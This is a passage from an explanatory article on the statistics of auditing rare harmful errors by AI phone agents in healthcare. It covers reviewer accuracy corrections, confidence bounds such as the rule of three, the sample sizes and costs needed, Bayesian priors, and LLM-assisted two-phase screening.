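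These reviewers raise a false alarm on only one in 200 error-free calls, and some of those could be simple slips. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* describes three reviews in which a physician marked a death as "definitely preventable" and then put the chance that it was preventable at 0%, 4% or 5%. The researchers noticed only because the form included the question twice. On a form with one box for "harmful error", a slip like that would have counted as an error.

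With this specificity, the reported rate would be 0.5% even if the agent never made a harmful error. Improvements would also be hard to detect. If a new version halved the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the reported rate would fall only from 0.58% to 0.54%, and the hospital might conclude that the update had made little difference.

Reviewer mistakes can make the estimated error rate too high or too low. As errors become more common, reviewers miss more of them and there are fewer error-free calls to flag by mistake. For these reviewers, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 2.4%, and above that the audit underestimates the error rate. The same reviewers could therefore be wrong in opposite directions when they audit minor errors and harmful ones.

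### Correcting the rate

If auditors know how accurate their reviewers are, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. It starts from the calculation above. If R is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

Reported rate = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

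The first term is the errors that reviewers catch, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for R gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

R = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the exact reported rate of 0.5795%, the corrected rate is (0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000795 / 0.795 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

The correction works this well only because the example uses the exact specificity. If the auditors assume a specificity of 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the numerator becomes 0.005795 − 0.006 and the estimated error rate is −0.03%, which is impossible. If they assume 99.6%, the estimate is 0.23%, more than double what it is with the exact value. Sensitivity matters far less. If the auditors assume 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the estimate is still 0.11% or 0.09%.

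The estimate is negative because reviewers with a specificity of 99.4% would be expected to flag 0.6% of calls even if there were no errors, and these reviewers flagged fewer. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result rules out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. In a small audit, it can also happen by chance. If the reviewers checked 1,000 calls and flagged four, the corrected rate would be −0.13% even with the right specificity. Auditors shouldn't replace a negative estimate with zero without saying so, because readers could take that to mean that the agent makes no errors.

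Auditors rarely know their reviewers' accuracy exactly, so they have to estimate it from calls for which they already know the right answer. That adds uncertainty to the corrected rate, whose variance has three parts:

Var(R̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)R̂²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − R̂)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, R̂ is the corrected rate, and n is the number of calls in the audit. The auditors estimated sensitivity from m calls known to contain an error, and specificity from r calls known to be error-free. When errors are rare, R̂² is close to zero, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in R̂. But (1 − R̂)² is close to 1, so it barely reduces the contribution from uncertainty about specificity.

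Suppose auditors review 10,000 calls and test their reviewers on 50 calls with a known error and 1,000 without. With the figures above, the corrected rate would be 0.1% with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points, three times the rate. About 90% of the variance would come from uncertainty about specificity, and less than 0.1% from uncertainty about sensitivity.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had checked a similar test against a laboratory method. The test correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people (94.1% sensitivity) and 31 of 32 uninfected people (96.9% specificity). Correcting for these error rates reduced the survey's estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from having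 only 32 uninfected people in the comparison. If the one false positive among them had tested negative, the estimated specificity would have been 100% and the corrected rate about 5.7%.

For most call audits, removing the false alarms is more practical than correcting for them. In 10,000 calls, the reviewers in this example would flag about 58, of which eight would be true errors. A senior physician could recheck all 58 in a day or two. If the physician dismissed every false alarm and kept every true error, eight would remain, or 0.08%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% would give the true rate of 0.1%. The result would then depend on the physician's judgment. If the physician wrongly upheld five of the 50 false alarms, the final estimate would be 0.16%, which is still much closer to the true rate than the 0.58% the reviewers flagged.

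The division by sensitivity makes up for the errors that the reviewers missed, so auditors still need to measure how many they miss.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An audit team can measure sensitivity with seeded calls, which contain an error the team has planted. The team mixes them into the reviewers' normal work without saying which they are, counts how many the reviewers flag, and removes them before calculating the agent's error rate. Seeding calls is easier with phone agents than with human callers because the agent's voice is synthetic. The team can take a real call, generate one new reply in the same voice, and leave everything the patient said unchanged.

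Farrow and colleagues' method for written answers would transfer well. They planted one error at a time, so nothing else differed between the two versions. Two AI models first had to agree that a type of error made sense for an answer, since an answer that mentions no medicine can't contain a wrong dose. Another model then made the change, a program checked that it had changed nothing else, and a further model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care.

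Clinicians should then check the planted errors too. In about a fifth of their verdicts, clinicians in that study judged that the change would not affect diagnosis or management. If an audit team planted similar errors and counted a miss whenever a reviewer passed one, it would underestimate sensitivity, because some of those passes would be reasonable judgements.

A few dozen seeded calls can be enough. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. This interval is wide, but in the earlier example the corrected rate would range only from 0.09% to 0.12%. The team should spread the seeded calls across the different kinds of error, because reviewers who catch every wrong dose may still miss most omissions. Some of the seeded errors should be audible only on the recording.

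Seeded calls probably make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. People tend to plant errors they can imagine, but real agents also make errors nobody expected. Reviewers may notice a slight change in the sound where the planted reply begins. If they find a planted error in every tenth call, they may also listen more carefully than they would if harmful errors turned up once in a thousand calls.

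Specificity is much harder to measure, because the team needs thousands of calls that it knows to be free of errors, and it can't assume that ordinary calls are. Farrow and colleagues had this problem when they used an online search to check the claims in 380 pairs of answers. The search often caught the planted error, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and the researchers could not tell whether these flags were false alarms or pointed to real mistakes by the AI that wrote the answers.

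Reviewers' specificity is hard to measure precisely, even on error-free calls. If it is truly 99.5%, testing reviewers on 1,000 such calls gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Testing them on 10,000 reduces the standard error to 0.07 points, which is still large beside a true agent error rate of 0.1%. Experts would also have to establish the truth about those 10,000 calls, and a team with enough experts to do that would have little need for ordinary reviewers.

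### What happens when more people review each case

The best-known demonstration that reviewer error can inflate a rare-event rate is Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's 2001 review of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Their review appeared during a fierce argument over an Institute of Medicine report, which had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as "probably or definitely preventable". Those figures were similar to earlier ones.

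But Hayward and Hofer found that when one reviewer was sure better care would have saved a patient, most others who read the same record usually disagreed. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, they estimated that only 0.5% of those who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with optimal care. Part of the fall from 6% to 0.5% comes from asking a stricter question, since many of these patients would have died soon anyway, and the rest comes from no longer treating one physician's opinion as the truth.

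Suppose, for example, that four physicians put the chance that a death was preventable at 70%, 10%, 5% and 0%. The average is about 21%, so by a 50% threshold the death doesn't count as preventable. Now suppose a hospital has 100 deaths like this one and assigns one randomly chosen physician to review each. In about 25 of them, that physician will be the one who says 70%, so the hospital will report that about 25% of the deaths were preventable. If all four physicians review every death and the hospital averages their ratings, it will report that none were preventable.

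Reviewer mistakes tend to inflate the rate, because most real ratings are close to zero. In the Hayward and Hofer data, as reanalysed in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, the average rating was 12.4%, but half were 5% or lower and a third were exactly zero. An unusually harsh reviewer can easily push a death over the threshold, while an unusually lenient one makes little difference to a death already far below it. Harmful errors in phone calls are likely to be skewed the same way.

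Later work is consistent with this. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, found that a single reviewer tended to overestimate how often errors occurred, and that using several reviewers improved accuracy. Training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice, but their agreement was still only moderate.

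One critic of Hayward and Hofer's result, writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), argued that many physicians didn't want to believe the Institute of Medicine's figures and may have been biased, perhaps unconsciously, towards calling deaths unpreventable. If most reviewers share a bias, averaging their ratings won't remove it. The data on reviewer disagreement were also limited, because only 29 of the 111 deaths had more than two reviews.

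Averaging can also hide real errors. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100, and only 2.6% of the ratings were above 50. The researchers then used a latent class model, which groups cases with similar patterns of ratings and so allows for reviewers' mistakes without requiring known right answers. It placed 8.4% of the deaths in a group that they called "possibly preventable", though even in that group half of the ratings were expected to be 25 or lower. The model is useful when several people have reviewed every case, but its usual form assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

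A reviewer who disagrees with all the others may be mistaken or may have better evidence. If ten nurses had reviewed Mr Harris's call and only one had played the recording, the other nine would have found no error. Averaging the ten verdicts would have passed the call and made the nurse who heard "calf" look like an outlier.

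## How many calls are needed when harmful errors are rare

Even perfect reviewers can learn little about a rare error from a few hundred calls. The sample sizes calculated here assume that reviewers never miss a harmful error or raise a false alarm, and that auditors draw a simple random sample from a much larger number of calls. Real audits need more calls than this, because reviewers flag some error-free calls by mistake and calls from the same patient or site tend to resemble each other.

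### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here n is the number of reviewed calls and p̂ is the share of them with an error. If reviewers find no errors, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many calls they reviewed. If they find one error in 1,000 calls, the interval runs from −0.1% to 0.3%.

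The formula goes wrong because it estimates the sampling error from the observed error rate. If a sample happens to contain too few errors, the estimated rate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

A larger sample can make the 95% Wald interval less likely to contain the true error rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper limit for these samples is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 observations and just below it at 592, so their intervals all miss the true rate at the larger size.

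Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. A possible rate p belongs in the interval if:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. If reviewers find four errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which they would find four or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which they would find four or more only 2.5% of the time.

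| 95% interval, 1,000 calls | No errors found | Four errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.01% to 0.79% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.16% to 1.02% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.11% to 1.02% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually somewhat wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend other intervals, including Wilson's, for general use.

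Safety audits mostly need an upper bound on the error rate, and Brown and colleagues point out that one-sided intervals behave differently from two-sided ones. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) explains that a good one-sided interval is harder to construct when errors are rare, because the binomial distribution is then lopsided. With no errors in 3,000 calls, Wilson's one-sided 95% bound is 0.090% and Clopper–Pearson's is 0.100%. Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice here because, if the true rate were 0.090%, a sample of 3,000 calls would contain no errors about 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

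### The rule of three

When reviewers find no errors, anyone can work out the Clopper–Pearson upper bound by hand. If each call has a chance p of containing a harmful error, the chance that all n calls are free of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Zero harmful errors in 3,000 calls therefore gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million calls would contain 1,000 harmful errors.

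James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the 1983 examples. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. If the two dyes were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is little evidence that the new dye is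 safer.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the data rather than the most likely one, so treating it as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using that figure and 5.3% using the authors' best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, so the cautious figure made her result look less worrying. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it compared an agent with the upper bound for its nurses' error rate, because this would make the agent look better.

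Upper bounds also shouldn't be added together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If 3,000 calls contain none of the five kinds of error, the upper bound is 0.1% for each kind and also 0.1% for all five together, whereas adding the bounds would give 0.5%.

Readers also need to know whether a bound is one-sided. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound when no errors are found. For 3,000 calls with no errors, that limit is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for a one-sided 95% bound.

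### When the reviewers find an error

A single error raises the bound by more than half. The auditors now need the rate at which a sample would contain either no errors or one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 4.74/n, which is 0.16% for 3,000 calls.

| Harmful errors in 3,000 calls | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
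| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

A hospital that finds one error in its first 3,000 calls can't simply review another 1,750 and, if they contain no errors, claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One error in 4,750 calls would support that claim if the hospital had planned to review 4,750 from the start, but extending the audit gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass the first stage 5.0% of the time and the second a further 2.6%, so the hospital's confidence would be about 92%. Auditors can extend an audit if they plan the extension in advance and set stricter limits to allow for it.

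The rule of three also works for at-risk calls, but a sample usually contains few of them. If 1% of calls involve an urgent symptom, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 such calls. If the agent misses none of the symptoms, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Auditors could therefore report from the same sample that fewer than 1 in 1,000 calls contain a missed urgent symptom and that the agent may miss as many as one in ten urgent symptoms.

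### What a clean record costs

If a review takes 15 minutes and two people review each call, every call costs half an hour of clinicians' time.

| Rate to rule out | Calls needed, all free of harmful errors | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 150,000 |

A reviewer who spends 1,500 hours a year listening to calls could do the first audit alone. The second would take ten such reviewers a year, and the third would take a hundred.

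Even a good agent will often fail these audits. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half of the 1 in 1,000 limit, will complete 3,000 calls without a harmful error only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% will do so 74% of the time. Good agents would pass more often if auditors reviewed more calls and allowed some errors. With 17,000 calls and up to ten errors allowed, the agent with a rate of 0.05% would pass about 76% of the time, and a pass would still show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. This audit would take 8,500 reviewer hours, compared with 1,500 for 3,000 calls.

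Fewer calls are enough if the hospital only wants to know about calls that have already happened. Mr Harris's hospital had 40,000 connected calls in the month. If reviewers checked a random 18,000 of them and found no harmful errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that the whole month contained no more than four, or 1 in 10,000. This smaller sample is enough because it includes nearly half of the month's calls. But most hospitals want to know how the agent will do next month, and for that they need the full 30,000.

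### Finding, measuring and comparing

Ruling out a high rate is the cheapest thing an audit can do with a rare error, and hospitals often want more.

Developers may only want an example of the error so they can fix it. If the error occurs in a fraction p of calls, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an error that occurs in 1% of calls, this chance reaches 99% at 459 calls. Muppalla rounded this to 450 when explaining Hippocratic AI's testing, and said it takes about 1,900 tests to see the error ten times. These figures assume independent calls, so 459 variations on the same few scenarios would reveal less. For an error that occurs in 1 in 10,000 calls, a 99% chance of seeing it takes about 46,000 calls.

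Reviewers cannot estimate the error rate precisely from a single error. If they find one error in 459 calls, the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 1.2%, a two-hundredfold range.

Measuring the rate requires a certain number of errors, however many calls it takes to find them. If reviewers find x errors, the 95% interval extends by a fraction of about 1.96/√x on either side of the estimate. For an estimate within ±50%:

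1.96/√x = 0.5, so x = (1.96/0.5)² ≈ 15

If harmful errors occur in 1 of every 10,000 calls, auditors need about 154,000 calls to find the roughly 15 errors required for an estimate within ±50%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, uses the same formula but recommends it only when more than 30 events are expected. With 15 errors, the exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it, so ±50% is only approximate. An estimate within ±20% needs 96 errors, or about 960,000 calls.

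Comparing two versions of an agent is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the old version makes harmful errors in 0.02% of calls and the new one in 0.01%. The number of calls that auditors need from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The result is about 235,000 calls per version. Reviewers would find roughly 47 errors in the old version's calls and 24 in the new version's. If the new version's error rate had fallen only to 0.018%, they would need about 7.5 million calls from each version.

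Kalra and Paddock treat one of the two rates as known and test only whether the other is lower, which requires fewer calls. By their formula, about 62,000 calls from the new version would be enough. A hospital could use this test only if it knew the old version's error rate precisely, which would have required a very large audit.

| Goal, for errors in about 1 in 10,000 calls | Calls | Reviewer hours |
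|---|---|---|
| Rule out a higher rate, if no errors appear | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Have a 99% chance of seeing at least one error | 46,000 | 23,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within about ±50% | 154,000 | 77,000 |
| Tell 0.02% from 0.01% with 80% power | 470,000 (both versions) | 235,000 |

Drug researchers also distinguish between ruling out a rate and comparing two rates. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that might harm the liver. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough to show a rate below 2.4 per 1,000 if no liver problems appeared. But they expected about 16 of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they also needed comparisons with people who had not taken it. For one of these comparisons, they calculated that 80% power required another 10,000 patients.

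### AMIE: no safety stops in 100 chats

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a clean record can prove. In the study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, the AI was causing the patient significant distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

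The physicians didn't stop any of the chats. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account, presents this as evidence of "conversational safety". That is partly fair, because if one chat in 20 had needed a stop, 100 chats would almost certainly have included at least one. But the upper bound on the share of chats needing a stop is about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits scheduled during the study, and if similar patients had chatted with AMIE before every one, up to 43 chats could have needed a stop.

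A chat can also contain an error without needing to be stopped. The supervising physician stepped in three times with a remark: once to check symptoms that might have signalled an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. AMIE plainly made a mistake in the last case, and an auditor might count the second as an omission. If all three counted as errors, the estimate would be 3% and the upper bound 7.6%.

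The study provides no bound on the rate of harmful errors in emergencies. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and AMIE sent nobody to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle such patients in practice "remains unstudied". They also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Patients had to use a computer instead of a phone, and the chats were typed, so the study provides no evidence about mishearing.

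When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. The AMIE researchers looked thoroughly, with a doctor watching every chat, but studied few patients. Hippocratic AI's claim of zero significant safety incidents covers 200 million interactions, but its weakness is how thoroughly those interactions were checked. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5 in 100 million on the incident rate, but only if somebody had checked every interaction.

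### Why old calls may not count

A hospital that can't review 30,000 calls at once might review 1,000 a month and add up the results. After 30 months without a harmful error, it would have reviewed 30,000 calls, giving an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the harmful error rate.

That bound applies to the average rate over the 30 months. If the vendor updated the agent at the start of the last month, only the last 1,000 calls came from the current version, and those calls alone give an upper bound of 0.3%. Suppose the earlier versions never made a harmful error, but the new one makes them in 0.2% of calls. The last 1,000 calls would have about a 14% chance of containing no harmful errors, and the hospital would then report a bound of 0.01% for an agent whose true rate is 20 times as high.

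Updates are common. Muppalla said Hippocratic AI had shipped five versions of its product. Even the small AMIE study changed models halfway through. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was responding too slowly, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting minimal loss of performance. The 3% bound therefore applies to a mix of the two models. For either model alone, 50 chats without a stop give a bound of about 6%.

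Even if updates fix errors, old results don't necessarily overstate the current error rate. Engineers once hoped to account for such fixes with reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how it fell as earlier bugs were fixed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) tested this idea on published data. In one program, removing successive bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%, but very unevenly. One fix reduced it fortyfold, while the next reduced it by only a fifth.

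Even if the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the reliability required of flight-control software, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Such a trend is even less reliable for language models, because retraining a model to fix one problem can cause new ones.

The mix of patients can change too, and the per-call error rate changes with it. If a hospital starts using its agent for heart patients and the share of urgent calls rises from 1% to 5%, a rate of 1 missed emergency in 10,000 calls becomes 1 in 2,000, even if the software stays the same. A flu season could have a similar effect.

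Pooling calls across versions is easier to defend when the vendor can show that an update changed only something minor, such as the greeting, and the mix of patients has stayed the same. Auditors should still publish the results for each version separately, so that readers can decide which calls to count.

### What a Bayesian prior buys

Auditors can use Bayesian statistics to include older or weaker evidence without treating it as equal to new calls. They start with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible error rate is before they review any calls. They then update the prior with the results of the review to get a posterior. Given the prior and the reviewed calls, there is a 95% probability that the true error rate is below the Bayesian upper bound.

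The usual prior for an error rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is equivalent to having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* calls. If reviewers then find *r* errors in *n* calls, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

Auditors who don't want to favour any answer often choose a "noninformative" prior, but there are several such priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After 3,000 calls with no harmful errors, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.1%, almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.064%.

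Without a prior, the hospital would have to review about 1,700 more clean calls to reach 0.064%. The Jeffreys prior gives the same bound without any more calls because it starts with more weight near zero, and that weight remains after the clean calls rule out high rates. The difference between 0.1% and 0.064% therefore comes from an assumption, not from the reviewed calls. Winkler and colleagues show that priors with even more weight near 0% and 100% can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero with the same data. They also point out that these symmetrical priors give a 50% chance to rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a rare event.

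Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use an informative prior that openly states what they already know. For the new X-ray dye, they chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound on the risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Using this prior is sensible if the new dye resembles the old one, but 167 patients are too few to show that it does.

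In a call audit, an informative prior might come from test calls. Suppose a vendor's clinicians have made 10,000 test calls without finding a harmful error. The hospital has to judge how much weight to give each test call, because it can't calculate the right weight. If it counts each one as a real call, adding its own 3,000 clean calls gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.023%. If it counts each one as a tenth of a real call, because actors describe symptoms more clearly than patients do, the bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075%.

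A strong prior also reduces how much a harmful error raises the bound. If reviewers found one harmful error in the 3,000 calls, the bound would be 0.16% without a prior and 0.036% if the test calls counted in full. Even after finding a harmful error, the hospital would report a bound well below the one that 3,000 clean calls would give without a prior.

This dependence on the prior doesn't go away in larger studies. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later mailing-list post on Kalra and Paddock's problem, agrees that it is more realistic to start with some confidence in a car, because no company would build one without extensive precautions. But it adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A hospital may reasonably use a prior when deciding whether to keep an agent. If it publishes the result, it should also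 give the bound without the prior, because a vendor and a patient are unlikely to share the same prior beliefs.

### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem earlier with flight software. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one failure would take an average of 10 billion hours to appear, or more than a million years of testing with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level.

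Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure their safety, using the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate, because deaths would be rarer.

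Testing a phone agent for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is far easier than testing for one in a billion, and a busy agent makes 10,000 calls in days. But somebody has to listen to a call to find out that the agent missed a blood clot, whereas people usually notice a fatal car crash. Butler and Finelli point out that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than running the program. At 40,000 calls a month, an agent would make 300,000 calls in less than eight months, but ten full-time reviewers would need ten years to check them.

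## Using automated screening to find rare errors

A language model could score 300,000 calls in days instead of years. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest that checks more than a million items a day this way.

An automated rater is a language model that scores or flags calls in place of a human reviewer. Automated raters make mistakes, so it is safer to use them to select calls for clinicians to review than to determine which calls contain errors.

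### The two-phase audit

In the first phase, the rater scores every call in the sampling frame. In the second, clinicians review all or most of the flagged calls and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The two groups are strata, so the auditors weight them as in any stratified sample:

R̂ = (1/N) × (x₁ × N₁/n₁ + x₂ × N₂/n₂)

N is the number of calls in the frame. The rater flags N₁ of them, and clinicians review n₁ of those and find x₁ errors. N₂, n₂ and x₂ are the same figures for the unflagged calls. This formula counts only the errors that clinicians find, so a poor rater makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

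Suppose 100,000 calls contain 50 harmful errors, and the rater flags 2,000 calls that include 40 of the 50. Clinicians review all 2,000 flagged calls and a random 3,000 of the other 98,000. For now, assume that the clinicians make no mistakes.

The clinicians find all 40 flagged errors. There is a 73% chance that the 3,000 unflagged calls they review include none of the ten missed errors, in which case the estimate is 40 errors, or 0.04%. But by the rule of three, finding no errors in 3,000 calls gives an upper bound of 0.1%, which is 98 of the 98,000 unflagged calls, so the total could be as high as 138. If the clinicians find one error among the unflagged calls, it counts as about 33 errors, and the estimate rises to 73.

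The alternative is to spend the same 5,000 reviews on calls drawn at random from all 100,000.

| | Two-phase audit | 5,000 random calls |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, on average | About 40 | 2.5 |
| Most likely estimate | 40 errors | 40 errors (two found, each counting as 20) |
| Standard error | 18 errors | 31 errors |
| Upper bound with that result | 138 errors | 126 errors |

Screening finds far more errors than random sampling, giving the developers 40 examples to fix instead of two or three. The total must therefore be at least 40, whereas two errors in a random sample would be compatible with a total as low as seven. Screening also reduces the standard error of the estimate by about 40%.

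The upper bound doesn't improve, because the clinicians spent 2,000 of their reviews on flagged calls and had only 3,000 left for the other 98,000. To show that the rater had missed no more than ten errors, they would have to review about 23,000 unflagged calls without finding an error. The hospital also can't tell how sensitive its rater is. The true figure in this example is 80%, but the results would also fit 29%, with 40 of 138 errors caught.

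If the hospital cares more about estimating the error rate than about finding errors, clinicians should review fewer flagged calls. Reviewing 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged calls would reduce the standard error slightly, from 18 errors to 17, but would find only about 20 errors.

Real clinicians also raise false alarms, which distort the estimate far more when they occur in unflagged calls. With a specificity of 99.5%, clinicians would wrongly find errors in about 15 of the 3,000 unflagged calls. Each would count as 33 errors, adding nearly 500 nonexistent errors to the estimate. A senior physician should therefore recheck every error that reviewers report in an unflagged call.

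### Using scores instead of flags

A rater that gives each call a risk score provides more information than one that only flags calls. Dobi and colleagues use such scores at Pinterest to measure how often people see posts that break its rules. A post's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views, and a small constant gives even very low-scoring posts some chance. Sampling weights then correct for the unequal chances. Over a year, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels.

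Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, selecting posts with probability proportional to their score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself, because the few low-scoring violations that entered the sample had very large weights. Less accurate scores widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased.

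At Pinterest, a language model also labels the selected posts, and people check only some of its labels. This is riskier than a two-phase audit in which clinicians judge every selected call, because when errors are rare, a few false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated error rate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically produce no failures, which doesn't show how often failures occur. It proposes that laboratory researchers make a failure more common until they can measure it, then work back to its original rate. Auditors can't do this with calls that have already taken place.

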